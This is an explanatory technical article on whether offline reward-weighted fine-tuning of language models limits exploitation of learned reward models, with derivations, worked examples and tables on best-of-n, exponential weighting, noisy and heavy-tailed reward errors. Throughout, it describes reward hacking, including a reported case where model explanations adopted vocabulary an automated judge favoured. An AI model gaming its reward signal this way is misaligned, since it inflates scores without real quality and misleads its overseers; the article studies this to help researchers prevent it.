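# Whether offline reward-weighted training limits exploitation of learned reward models

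## What are reward-weighted training and reward-model exploitation?

Reward-weighted training fine-tunes a language model on responses that have already been scored. As in ordinary supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to make the responses in a dataset more probable, but responses with higher scores get more weight. The scores usually come from a reward model, a neural network trained on judgments of which of two responses is better. Reward models make mistakes, and training can raise the score by exploiting those mistakes, which leaves the responses no better or makes them worse. Researchers call this reward hacking or reward-model exploitation. It is a well-known problem in online reinforcement learning (online RL), where the language model keeps generating new responses for the reward model to grade. Some researchers argue that reward-weighted training on a fixed dataset is less prone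 to it.

In reinforcement learning terms, the policy is the language model being trained, treated as a probability distribution π(y | x) over responses y to a prompt x. The reference policy, π_ref, is the same model before any reward-based training. Researchers measure how far the policy drifts from π_ref during training.

### From preference judgments to a proxy reward

A reward model starts from comparisons. An annotator reads a prompt and two responses and marks the better one. Developers then take a language model, add a small output layer that turns a prompt and response into a single number r(x, y), and fit that number to the annotators' choices. The usual assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, under which the probability that an annotator prefers y₁ to y₂ is σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ is the logistic function. Equal scores mean even odds, a lead of one point means about 73%, and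 a lead of three points about 95%. As Lambert (2026) sets out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the loss for each comparison is

−log σ(r(x, y_chosen) − r(x, y_rejected)).

This formula uses only the difference between the two responses' scores. Both responses answer the same prompt, so any amount the network adds to the scores of all responses to that prompt cancels out. The comparisons therefore provide little information about how scores on different prompts relate, which matters for some ways of choosing weights.

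The resulting score is the proxy reward, and the quality it is meant to measure is the true reward. The two can differ for several reasons. The labels are noisy because annotators often disagree. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) puts typical agreement between human annotators at 60–75%, and the reward models trained in that study predicted held-out preferences with about the same accuracy. There may also be too little data. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found that reward models of every size they tried did barely better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. A reward model can also learn a rule that holds for the responses in its training data but fails elsewhere. For example, if longer answers were always better in the comparisons, the model may reward length well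 past the point where it helps. Finally, annotators' choices are an imperfect record of what people want.

### Exploitation and overoptimization

Exploitation means gaining proxy reward through the reward model's errors rather than through better responses. Overoptimization is the stage at which further gains in proxy reward lower true reward. Substantial exploitation can occur before this stage.

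A simple case that Gao and colleagues work through makes the difference plain. Suppose the proxy reward equals the true reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. Picking responses with high proxy reward then picks partly for quality and partly for lucky noise. For a response whose proxy reward lies d above the average, the expected true reward lies above its own average by

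d × Var(true) / (Var(true) + Var(noise)).

If true reward and the proxy's error have equal variances, a response that scores two points above average on the proxy is, on average, one point above average in true reward. Half of the apparent gain is exploitation, but true reward keeps rising as long as proxy reward does. True reward falls only if there are errors of another kind, such as the rule about length, that get worse as the policy moves toward the responses where they occur.

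Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, distinguishes exploitation from overoptimization because an exploit may exist from the start, or may raise the proxy score without changing quality. In one production system that Wahi reports, a prompt change raised the pass rate for a model's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% because the explanations had adopted vocabulary that the automated judge scored highly. The system's precision at finding defects stayed the same rather than falling, so this was exploitation without overoptimization.

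The natural measure of exploitation is how much the proxy gap has grown from its value under the reference policy. The proxy gap is the policy's average proxy reward minus its average true reward, with both on a common scale. The size of the gap alone can mislead, because a reward model that overrates every response by the same constant has a gap but still ranks every response correctly, which leaves nothing to exploit. To account for this, Gao and colleagues shift every reward model so that the initial policy's average score is zero.

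Papers define reward hacking differently. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) counts only behaviour that raises proxy reward and lowers true reward. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) counts any improvement in a measured objective that comes through the objective's omissions or artifacts, and it lists exploitation of learned rewards alongside other kinds, such as gaming visible software tests. Under the narrower definition, a training method could show no reward hacking even if much of its measured progress came from the reward model's errors.

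### Measuring drift and damage

To say how hard a training method has pushed against a reward model, researchers commonly report the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the trained policy and the reference policy:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = average of [log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x)] over responses y from π.

KL divergence is zero when the two distributions agree, and it grows fast when the policy often produces responses that the reference policy almost never would. If training raises the probability of one response from 1% to 50% and shrinks all the others in proportion, the divergence is about 1.6 nats (units based on natural logarithms). KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved, which is only loosely related to how much it has been optimized. A policy can move a long way without changing the reward, and a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal. Gao and colleagues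 found that online RL produced far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling, a simpler method, and they advise against using KL divergence to compare the amount of optimization across methods.

Best-of-n draws n responses from a policy, scores them with the reward model and returns the one with the highest proxy reward, without any training. A larger n optimizes the proxy reward more strongly. The divergence from the original policy is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, and many papers, including that of Gao and colleagues, treat this bound as exact. The bound is about 1.4 nats for n = 10, 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10 for n = 60,000, so the number of samples needed for each further nat grows rapidly.

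Measuring the damage is harder, because nobody can read off the true reward, and asking people to judge every response at every stage of training costs too much. Gao and colleagues got round this with an experimental design that most later work has copied. A large reward model plays the part of the human annotators, and its score, the gold reward, stands in for true reward. In their version:

1. An initial policy, in most runs a model of 1.2 billion parameters that they had fine-tuned on human demonstrations, generates pairs of responses to the same prompts.
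2. The gold model, with 6 billion parameters, scores both, and the higher score wins. This yields 100,000 comparisons, of which they held back a tenth for validation.
3. They train smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the comparisons alone.
4. They optimize against a proxy by best-of-n or online RL, and score the resulting responses with both the proxy and the gold model.

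As KL divergence increased, the gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. The gap between the two scores indicates the extent of exploitation, and overoptimization begins where the gold score peaks.

In a later version of this setup, Coste and colleagues used a gold model of 7 billion parameters and proxies of 7 million to 1.3 billion, and flipped a quarter of the labels in some runs to imitate human disagreement. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion and up to 300,000 comparisons. Besides best-of-n, they tested something close to reward-weighted training. They drew 8,192 responses to each test prompt from the reference policy, gave each a weight that rose exponentially with its proxy reward, and computed the weighted average of gold reward.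 This procedure doesn't train a network on the weighted responses, so it shows how reweighting affects a fixed pool but not how a model would generalize from it. Under both methods, the highest gold reward they could reach grew very slowly, roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

The design favours optimistic results. The proxy and gold reward models are similar neural networks and may share errors, which would not show up in the gap between their scores. The gold score also doesn't capture any mismatch between annotators' labels and what people actually want, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge.

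### The weighted loss

Reward-weighted training minimizes

L(π) = −Σ w(x, y) log π(y | x),

where the sum runs over the prompts and responses in the dataset and no weight w is negative. With every weight equal to 1, this is ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The choice of weights is what brings the reward model in, and Hu, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback*, set two common choices side by side.

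Exponential weighting gives a response with reward r the weight w = exp(r/β), where a smaller constant β favours high rewards more strongly. Hu and colleagues rescaled the rewards to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, which put most responses between −2.5 and 2.5, and set β to 5. A response at the top of that range then gets about 2.7 times the weight of one at the bottom. The ratio would be about 148 with β = 1 and about 22,000 with β = 0.5, where a handful of responses would determine nearly everything the policy learns.

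Filtering gives a weight of 1 to responses that score above a threshold and 0 to the rest. Hu and colleagues set the threshold at 0 on the rescaled rewards, which keeps the responses that scored above average. A common variant, which Lambert calls rejection sampling, generates perhaps 10 to 30 responses to each prompt and fine-tunes on the best of them. Keeping the best responses overall, rather than the best response to each prompt, may select several responses to one prompt and none to another. It also relies on score comparisons across prompts, which the reward model's training data barely constrain.

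The reward itself can also serve as the weight, if it is never negative. In *Learning to Clarify by Reinforcement Learning Through Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning*, Mukherjee, Lai and colleagues (2025) show that minimizing the loss is then a form of reinforcement learning, because the weighted log-likelihood is, up to a constant, a lower bound on the policy's expected reward. The bound is exact only when the policy equals the one that generated the data, and it loosens as training moves the policy away. They also tried subtracting the average reward first, which makes some weights negative. Training then directly pushes down the probability of poor responses, which it never does with non-negative weights.

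### Online RL and three things called "offline"

The standard algorithm for online RL on language models is proximal policy optimization (PPO). In each cycle, the current policy generates responses to a batch of prompts. The reward model scores the responses, and the algorithm usually subtracts a penalty that grows with the divergence from the reference policy. It then compares each result with the reward that a second network, the critic, predicted, and adjusts the policy in small steps to make better-than-expected responses more probable and worse-than-expected ones less probable. It then discards the batch, and the updated policy generates a new one. Hu and colleagues ran PPO for comparison, using batches of 1,024 responses and updating the policy on 128 at a time.

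Mukherjee and colleagues explain that the gradient of expected reward, in its basic form, is an average over responses from the current policy, so every update makes the old samples out of date and requires fresh ones. Their offline method averages the same expression, the reward times the gradient of the log-probability, over a dataset of responses from an earlier policy.

Papers use the word "offline" for at least three kinds of reward-weighted training. The simplest is a single pass over a fixed dataset that the reward model scores before training starts. Hu and colleagues drew about 100,000 responses from existing instruction and preference data, scored each once, and trained on the result. Mukherjee and colleagues generated their dataset with the initial policy and also made one pass over it.

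Rising-threshold training still uses a fixed dataset, but it trains the policy on that dataset several times, each time keeping only responses that score above a higher cut-off than before. Each pass therefore selects more strongly for high scores without adding new responses.

Reward-weighted training can also resample its data in rounds. In each round, the latest policy generates new responses, the reward model scores them, and the policy trains on the reweighted result. *Beyond Human Data* (2023) alternates in this way between sampling from the current policy and weighted maximum-likelihood training. Reinforced Self-Training (ReST), the method it simplifies, can combine resampling with training on fixed data, since one generated dataset can serve several training steps, as *Exploring Advanced Large Language Models with LLMsuite* (2024) describes. Each round resembles offline training because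 the data stay fixed while the policy trains. Over many rounds, however, the procedure approaches online RL, and if each round had only one update, weighted by the reward, it would be identical to the basic online method. The technique descends from reward-weighted regression, which Jan Peters and Stefan Schaal introduced in 2007. According to *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025), that algorithm was originally on-policy, meaning that it learned from the current policy's own behaviour.

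The distinction matters because the argument for offline training depends on support, the set of responses that a distribution or dataset gives non-zero probability. A dataset's support is a finite list, and the weighted loss can reinforce only the responses on it. A related concept, coverage, is the degree to which the dataset represents the responses that a target policy would produce. If the target policy would give a response half the time, but that response appears only once among 100,000 examples, it is in the dataset's support but poorly covered.

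An argument from support applies strictly only to single-pass and rising-threshold training, where the list never changes. With resampling, each round draws a new list from a policy that the previous round's rewards have already shifted. Even a fixed list limits only the training data, not what the policy can generate, because, as Wahi points out, a standard language model gives some positive probability to every finite sequence of words it is allowed to produce.

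## Why might a fixed dataset limit the exploitation of reward errors?

A reward model tends to be fairly accurate on responses like those in its training comparisons and much less accurate on unfamiliar ones. Online RL reinforces any high-scoring response the policy produces, so it can gradually move the policy toward unfamiliar responses that the reward model overrates. Reward-weighted training on a fixed dataset only weights existing responses, so it can't reinforce an overrated response that isn't in the dataset.

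*Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling* (Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues, 2023) says in its introduction that offline methods are "less prone to reward hacking" because they learn from a fixed dataset, but it offers no citation or test for this there. *ODIN* (2024) gives a slightly different reason, that offline algorithms refresh their data less often, and adds that hacking can still happen in the long term. *PCL-Reasoner-V1.5* (2026) says static datasets remove the feedback loops that make online training unstable.

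Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026) argue in *CroCo* that offline training uses the reward model as "a fixed labeler" when developers build the dataset, whereas online training creates a loop in which the policy adapts to the reward model's biases and then produces more responses that show them. They compared offline and online versions of direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse responses and doesn't weight responses by reward. On a set of Danish tasks, the offline version gained about 0.6 points over the starting model, while the online version stayed within 0.2 points of it. This result fits their explanation but doesn't establish it, because a failure to improve can have other causes. The online version also had only 16 responses per prompt, compared with 64 for the offline version.

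### Extrapolation error in offline RL

The idea has its roots in offline RL for robotics and games, where an agent must learn how to act from a fixed record of past behaviour. Many of these algorithms train a value function Q(s, a), a network that estimates the total reward an agent will collect if it takes action a in situation s and acts well afterwards. They train it toward the target

r + γ max Q(s′, a′),

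where r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next situation, γ discounts later rewards, and the maximum runs over all possible actions a′. Some of those actions never appear in the data, so nothing keeps the network's estimates for them realistic. The maximum tends to pick an action that the network overrates, and the inflated value then spreads to the estimates for earlier situations.

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, named this problem extrapolation error. In one experiment, they trained two agents to control a simulated robot, using the same algorithm and data, but only one agent chose the actions that produced the data. The other, which only learned from the recorded data, did worse in every trial. In another experiment, an agent trained on a million steps of expert behaviour soon began to take actions the expert would not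 have taken. Its value estimates diverged and it failed to learn. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) reports a similar problem in Atari games, where existing offline algorithms did worse than the policy that had collected the data.

The remedy was to keep the agent close to the data. Fujimoto and colleagues used a generative model to propose only actions similar to the recorded ones. Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, went further by never evaluating an unrecorded action. Their method uses the recorded actions to estimate the highest value among all actions the data-collecting policy could take. It then trains a policy by maximum likelihood on the recorded actions, with weights that rise exponentially with their estimated value. This step is reward-weighted training with a learned value in place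 of the reward.

This history supports a narrower claim than the one in the ReST paper. In offline RL, having only a fixed dataset created the danger, and algorithms protected against it by not relying on learned estimates outside the data. An offline algorithm without that restriction can exploit errors freely. *RENEW* (2026) describes the same failure when an agent plans inside a learned simulation of its environment. The simulation is unreliable in regions its training data doesn't cover, and the policy finds and exploits those regions.

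The two fields also differ in the effect of online training, which reduces extrapolation error in robotics but could increase exploitation in language models. Fujimoto and colleagues explain that an online robot that overrates an action will try it, receive the real reward and correct its estimate. A language model trained online against a frozen reward model gets the same inflated score each time it repeats an overrated response. Generating new samples helps it find the reward model's errors but doesn't correct them unless developers collect fresh human judgments and retrain the reward model.

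### What reweighting can reach

Let μ(y | x) be the distribution that generated the dataset. With unlimited data and a network that can represent any distribution, the weighted loss is lowest at

π*(y | x) = μ(y | x) w(x, y) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the average weight under μ and makes the probabilities sum to one. To see why, note that the loss for a prompt equals Z(x) × KL(π* ‖ π) plus a constant. The divergence is smallest, at zero, when π matches π*. Since π* is a product of μ and the weight, it is zero wherever μ is zero, however highly the reward model would have scored the response.

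Peng, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Advantage-Weighted Regression*, derive exponential weights by maximizing expected advantage, meaning reward minus the average reward under μ, over policies within a fixed KL divergence of μ. The solution is μ multiplied by exp(advantage/β) and normalized. For a language model, the average reward depends only on the prompt, so it cancels out of the normalized policy. Gulcehre and colleagues give the corresponding result for filtering, where the ideal policy is the data distribution with everything below the threshold removed and the rest scaled up. Their μ is a mixture of the original training translations and the model's own samples.

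In this idealized setting, reweighting and online RL can have the same target. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the optimum for RL with a KL penalty of strength β as π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β), again normalized. If the reference policy generated the dataset, this is exactly the exponentially reweighted policy. In that case, μ doesn't exclude any responses, since a language model gives every response some probability. The protection must therefore come from the finite dataset, which omits most of the responses that μ could produce.

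A finite dataset limits how far reweighting can shift the distribution of responses. If n sampled responses to a prompt start with equal weight, the KL divergence of any reweighted distribution from the uniform one is log n minus the reweighted distribution's entropy. Entropy can't be negative, so the divergence is at most log n, which it reaches only when one response has all the weight. Filtering a distribution to its top fraction q multiplies the probability of each remaining response by 1/q, so the divergence is exactly log(1/q), or about 2.3 nats for the top tenth.

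Beirami and colleagues show that the best-of-n bound on KL divergence, log n − (n − 1)/n, can be far too high. If a policy has only two responses, each with probability one half, the KL divergence of the best-of-n policy from the original can never exceed log 2, or about 0.69 nats, however large n becomes.

The log n limit for reweighting applies to distance from the sample, not from the reference policy. A small sample of long responses is already very far from the reference policy, because a language model would give each of them a tiny probability. A limit on the probability of any single response is more useful. Averaged over random draws of the dataset, reweighting n samples from μ can raise a response's probability at most n-fold, because the response must first appear in the sample. The same limit applies to best-of-n, and for filtering the limit is 1/q.

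These ceilings also limit how much worse the reward model's errors can become. Let ε be its root-mean-square error on responses from the reference policy. An inequality in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) implies that if no response becomes more than M times as likely as under the reference policy, the average size of the error on the new policy's responses is at most a small constant times √M × ε. For best-of-n, M is n, so going from 1 sample to 100 raises the bound tenfold. A limit on KL divergence gives no such guarantee, because a rare response can become enormously more likely while the divergence stays moderate. Huang and colleagues note that under the KL-regularized optimum this increase can be exponential.

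### An example with one overrated response

Suppose a dataset contains four equally likely responses to a prompt, with proxy rewards of 1, 2, 2 and 3. With β = 1, their weights are e¹, e², e² and e³, or about 2.7, 7.4, 7.4 and 20.1. After dividing by the total, their shares are about 7%, 20%, 20% and 53%. The average proxy reward rises from 2 to about 2.5, and the KL divergence from the uniform distribution is 0.22 nats, well below the limit of log 4, or 1.39.

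Now suppose the reference policy produces a fifth response once in a thousand times. Its true reward is very low, but the reward model gives it a 10. If nobody sampled it, its share of the reweighted data is zero, but the exact KL-regularized optimum still includes it. Its probability times its weight is 0.001 × e¹⁰, or about 22, while the other four responses together contribute about 9.4. The fifth response therefore gets about 70% of the probability, 700 times what it had before, and the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy is 4.3 nats.

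Online RL might not reach that optimum, because it also has to sample the response before reinforcing it. But it keeps drawing new samples, and once it samples the response, each update can make the response more likely to appear again.

The fixed dataset avoids the problem in this example only because the bad response didn't turn up. With four samples for one prompt, the chance of missing it is 99.6%. But if 10,000 prompts each have a response like this, about 40 of the 40,000 samples will be bad ones. How much they matter depends on the weights:

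| Weighting | Share of total weight on the 40 bad responses |
|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.1% |
| Keep the top quarter of all samples | 0.4% |
| Keep the best of four for each prompt | 0.4% |
| Exponential, β = 5 | 0.5% |
| Exponential, β = 1, rescaled so that every prompt has equal total weight | 0.4% |
| Exponential, β = 1 | 70% |

In the last row, 40 of the 40,000 responses receive about 70% of the training weight. This matches their share in the exact optimum because a large dataset approximates the averages under μ, including the contribution of rare responses with huge weights. Rescaling the weights within each prompt keeps them from dominating training, although the bad response still takes more than 99% of the weight on the prompts where it appears. Peng and colleagues cap large weights because they can make gradients explode, but in this example a cap of 20 would also cut the bad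 responses' share from 70% to about 0.2%. A fixed dataset therefore offers much less protection alone than when combined with mild or bounded weights.

### The three premises

The argument depends on three claims about reward errors, search and the trained model. Each could be false in a particular training run even if the other two are true.

**Reward errors are worse away from the data.** *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect this. If a reward model can't represent human preferences exactly, training fits it as well as possible to responses from the initial policy. That fit is generally not the best one for a later policy's responses, even with more comparisons from the initial policy. Gulcehre and colleagues saw signs of this problem in machine translation. The reward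 model and human raters ranked the trained policies differently, and the reward model generalized worse as the policy moved away from the one that had generated the data.

However, "the data" can mean either the comparisons used to train the reward model or the scored responses used in reward-weighted training. A reward model is most reliable near the comparisons it learned from. *Sail into the Headwind* (2024) points out that these may not come from the initial policy, so a response can be in the policy's training set and still be unlike anything that annotators judged. Formal results usually rule out this problem by assumption. Huang and colleagues assume that the reward model has a small squared error on responses from the reference policy. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, assume that the reward model usually agrees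 with the true reward about which of two such responses is better.

Even when that assumption holds, a reward model can make large errors on rare responses. Overrating one response in a thousand by 10 points adds only 0.1 to the mean squared error, and a random test set of 500 responses would contain no such response about 60% of the time. Reward models also make errors on common responses, and reweighting can exploit those errors without leaving the data.

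Distance from the data may also be a poor guide to reward error. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, dispute the common belief that a policy kept close to familiar behaviour will exploit a reward model less. They used DPO to train three policies with weak, medium and strong penalties for departing from the reference policy, then trained each online against the average score of three reward models. The policy with the strongest penalty produced responses closest to the reward models' training data, but the three models' scores differed most on those responses. It also had the largest cumulative gap between proxy and true reward, 145.8 against 31.1 for the policy with the weakest penalty. This is weak evidence, since three settings will fall into a predicted order by chance one time in six, and the gap was negative for most of each run. They also measured exploitation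 during online training, so the result doesn't contradict the case for staying offline throughout.

**Reweighting can't search for reward errors.** This is strictly true during a single pass over fixed data, because the reward model scores each response once and no update leads to a new response for it to score. Online RL can move toward higher scores step by step. If slightly longer answers score higher, for example, the policy starts to write longer answers, and the reward model then scores answers longer than any the original policy was likely to produce.

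But developers may search extensively when they build the dataset. A response with a probability of one in a thousand has a 2.5% chance of appearing among 25 samples, a 10% chance among 100 and a 63% chance among 1,000. Gulcehre and colleagues generated these numbers of candidates per source sentence for their three translation datasets. Huang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the true reward lost by best-of-n grows roughly as √n × ε, because larger samples reach more of the rare responses on which the reward model can be badly wrong. Sriraman and Block prove that best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal for win rate, the chance that its response beats one from a comparison policy, but they agree that it remains open to reward hacking when n is large.

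A fixed dataset also restricts the search for good responses, because an excellent answer that was never sampled gets no weight. *PCL-Reasoner-V1.5* lists as a drawback of offline RL that performance is bounded by the best examples in the dataset. A method that improves the policy less may also exploit the reward model less, because it has optimized less. A fair comparison with online RL therefore has to consider both how much true reward each method gains and how much it exploits the reward model.

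**The trained model reproduces the reweighted data.** The limits on KL divergence and on the probability of individual responses apply to the ideal distribution π*, which training only approximates. Peng and colleagues describe the training step as a projection, which finds the policy closest to π* that the network can represent. The network uses the same parameters for every response, so reinforcing the responses in the dataset can also make others more likely, including ones the reward model never scored.

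## Which reward errors can reweighting exploit inside the dataset?

Even a fixed dataset contains responses that the reward model overrates, and these get too much weight in training when weights rise with the reward score. This can happen in a single pass over ordinary responses from the reference policy, without any search or drift toward unfamiliar text.

### Selection on noise

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares the effect to the winner's curse in auctions. The bidder with the highest estimate of an item's value wins, and that estimate is usually too high. Similarly, the reward model has usually overrated the response with the top score.

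Best-of-n and a milder version, soft best-of-n, each match a form of reward-weighted training. Soft best-of-n draws n responses and picks one with probability proportional to exp(r/β). If developers train on the best of n responses to each prompt, the ideal policy is the best-of-n policy. If they use exponential weights and rescale them so that every prompt has the same total weight, the ideal policy is the soft best-of-n policy. Theory about these two methods therefore applies directly to reward weighting, as long as the reference policy generated the dataset and the trained model reproduces the reweighted data.

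The size of the effect has an exact formula. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove that exponential weights w change the mean true reward by

Cov(true, w) / average w,

where the covariance and the average run over the reference policy's responses to a prompt. Replacing true reward with proxy reward gives the change in the proxy. Developers who can get gold scores for a sample of responses can thus estimate the exploitation before they train anything.

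The formula becomes simpler when true and proxy reward are jointly normal. Let the proxy reward p have mean m and variance s². Multiplying its density by the weight exp(p/β) gives

exp(−(p − m)²/2s²) × exp(p/β) ∝ exp(−(p − m − s²/β)²/2s²).

This is a normal distribution with the same variance and a mean that is s²/β higher. The weights depend only on the proxy reward, so they don't change the average true reward of responses with a given score. That average rises by Cov(true, proxy)/Var(proxy) for each point of proxy reward. The two means therefore change by

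- Var(proxy)/β for proxy reward, and
- Cov(true, proxy)/β for true reward.

Suppose quality and error are independent, each with variance 1, and β = 1. The proxy reward then has variance 2 and covariance 1 with true reward, so reweighting raises proxy reward by 2 and true reward by 1. As in Gao and colleagues' example with independent noise, this is exploitation without overoptimization. With β = 0.5, the gains double to 4 and 2. Filtering to the top tenth gives the same two-to-one ratio, raising proxy reward by about 2.5 and true reward by about 1.2. The reward model in this example is equally accurate everywhere, so exploitation doesn't require larger errors away from the data.

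The growing gap overstates the harm from independent errors under exponential weights. Each weight is the product of exp(true/β) and exp(error/β). If error is independent of quality, the second factor has the same average effect on good and bad responses, so the ideal policy has the same mean true reward as one trained with a perfect reward model and the same β. However, the errors move the policy further from the reference policy. In the example with β = 1, it moves 1 nat, while a perfect reward model would give the same improvement with 0.5 nats.

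Monteiro Paes and colleagues describe the damage from reward errors as growing exponentially with the size of the error and with 1/β. This applies only to errors related to quality, because their formula gives zero damage for errors independent of it. If the reward model overrates a kind of bad response by 2 points, each such response gets 7.4 times its correct weight at β = 1 and 55 times at β = 0.5.

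### When reweighting lowers true reward

In the normal case, true reward falls only if its covariance with the proxy is negative. Since the proxy is true reward plus error, this covariance equals Var(true) + Cov(true, error). For it to be negative, the reward model would have to overrate bad responses so strongly that it ranked pairs of responses worse than chance, and a modest set of held-out comparisons would reveal that.

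Reweighting can lower the mean true reward even when the reward model ranks well overall, if it ranks badly among the responses it scores highest. As 1/β increases, the mean true reward under exponential weights changes at a rate equal to Cov(true, proxy), computed under those weights. This covariance reflects the whole dataset when the weights are mild, but mostly the top-scoring responses as they sharpen. True reward can peak only where the covariance is zero, and Khalaf and colleagues use this condition to choose the sharpness of soft best-of-n.

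One experiment used 60,000 responses to a single prompt, all sampled from one model with 1.4 billion parameters. The proxy reward equaled the true reward except among the highest-scoring responses, where the relation was reversed. As n grew, true reward under best-of-n rose and then fell, so errors in the proxy did harm even when selection was limited to the model's own samples. Even when the reversal affected only the top 5% of responses, soft best-of-n with a well-chosen β achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n from about n = 50 onward.

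Reward errors can lower true reward even when they average zero at every level of quality. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, describe a case where quality follows a standard normal distribution. The reward model scores responses exactly if their quality is below −1 or above 1, and adds noise with a standard deviation of 2 to the middling ones. The effect on filtering is easy to calculate:

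| Responses kept | Share of dataset | Mean true reward |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0 |
| Score above 1 | 37% | 0.74 |
| Score above 3 | 5% | 0.34 |

With the stricter filter, about 97% of the remaining responses are middling ones whose scores were inflated by noise. Kwa and colleagues state that true reward approaches 0 as the threshold rises. It actually approaches 1, because the filter increasingly selects the best of the middling responses. Their point still holds, since true reward approaches a finite limit, whereas it would rise without limit if the noise were independent of quality.

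This example also contradicts Khalaf and colleagues' theorem that, for any bounded true reward, mean true reward has at most one turning point as selection gets stronger. Suppose true reward is 1 for responses between the 50th and 99th percentiles of proxy reward and for those above the 99.9999th, and 0 for all others. Mean true reward under best-of-n is then 0.49 for n = 1, 0.92 for n = 5, about 0.001 for n = 1,000 and nearly 1 for n = 10 million, so it turns twice. The theorem does hold if average true reward, as a function of proxy reward, rises to a single peak and then falls. Developers who tune the weights on gold scores should therefore check a range of settings rather than stop at the first peak.

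### Heavy-tailed errors

So far, very large errors have been very rare. An error distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of an error above x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. Power laws are an example. The difference shows in the largest error among n responses, which grows roughly as √(2 log n) for standard normal errors. If the probability of an error above x is 1/x³ for x ≥ 1, the largest error grows as the cube root of n. This power law has a slightly smaller standard deviation than the normal distribution, 0.87 against 1, but its extremes are far larger:

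| Responses | Largest normal error | Its share of exponential weight (β = 1) | Largest power-law error | Its share of exponential weight (β = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.3 | 6% | 4.6 | 17% |
| 10,000 | 3.7 | 0.25% | 21.5 | 99% |
| 1,000,000 | 4.8 | 0.007% | 100 | almost 100% |

The table gives typical values and assumes that the responses are equally good, so their scores differ only by error. If the errors are normal, the most overrated response makes up a smaller share of the total weight as the dataset grows. Under power-law errors, that response comes to dominate the total, and the policy learns to imitate it. The average weight also grows without limit in this case, so training has no ideal reweighted policy to approach.

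Filtering can't give one response so much weight, but it can still exploit reward errors. Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors are heavy-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has a sufficiently lighter tail, the mean true reward eventually returns to its unfiltered level as the filter gets stricter. This happens because a response that clears a very high threshold almost certainly did so through a huge error, which is unrelated to its quality. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. If the errors have tails as thin as the normal distribution's and quality has no upper limit, stricter filters keep improving true reward. Both results apply directly to filtering with unlimited data.

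The reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined didn't look heavy-tailed. They scored 16,000 responses from a chat model with a 7-billion-parameter reward model, and the scores were roughly normal. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. The best one scored only about 2 points above the chat model's average and was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require more than 13 nats of KL divergence. A fixed dataset would almost certainly not contain it. These results are reassuring about extreme scores, but the errors could still depend on quality even when scores look normal. Kwa and colleagues suggest that such dependence explains why Gao and colleagues saw overoptimization anyway.

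Sharp exponential weights are hard to average reliably even when rewards are normally distributed. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, calculate that with standard normal rewards and β = 0.1, estimating the average weight reliably would take about 10⁴⁰ samples. The ideal policy's typical response would score 10 standard deviations above the mean, while the best of 10,000 samples scores about 4. In any real dataset, a few top scorers would get nearly all the weight, and the result would resemble best-of-n. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) shows that the ideal policy's KL divergence from soft best-of-n is at most log(1 + C/n), where C depends on β and the distribution of rewards. The small sample limits both how far reweighting can exploit the reward model and how far it can improve the policy.

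Matrenok and colleagues replace each score with its percentile among the reference policy's responses to the same prompt. They fit the policy by regression, but the same percentiles would work in a weighted loss. Percentiles run evenly from 0 to 1 whatever the original scores, so with β = 0.1 no response would get more than about 10 times the average weight. This removes the effect of heavy tails, but a bad response that the reward model ranks first would still get the largest weight.

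Milder weights also give up some improvement. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tests soft selection among 75 candidates for controlling a robot. The unsteered policy completed 43.8% of tasks safely. Well-chosen settings raised that rate by about 8 to 9 percentage points, but very soft selection lost most of the gain. No setting was best on both safety and task completion for every type of reward error, so the benefit was modest.

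### Systematic errors

Some errors depend on a feature that many responses share. Suppose a reward model adds a bonus for length, so that the proxy reward is quality (the true reward) plus b times length, with both measured in standard deviations. At β = 1, if length is uncorrelated with quality and b = 0.5, reweighting makes the average response half a standard deviation longer, but true reward still rises by 1, as it would with a perfect reward model. If length instead has a correlation of −0.6 with quality and b = 2, proxy reward rises by 2.6 while true reward falls by 0.2.

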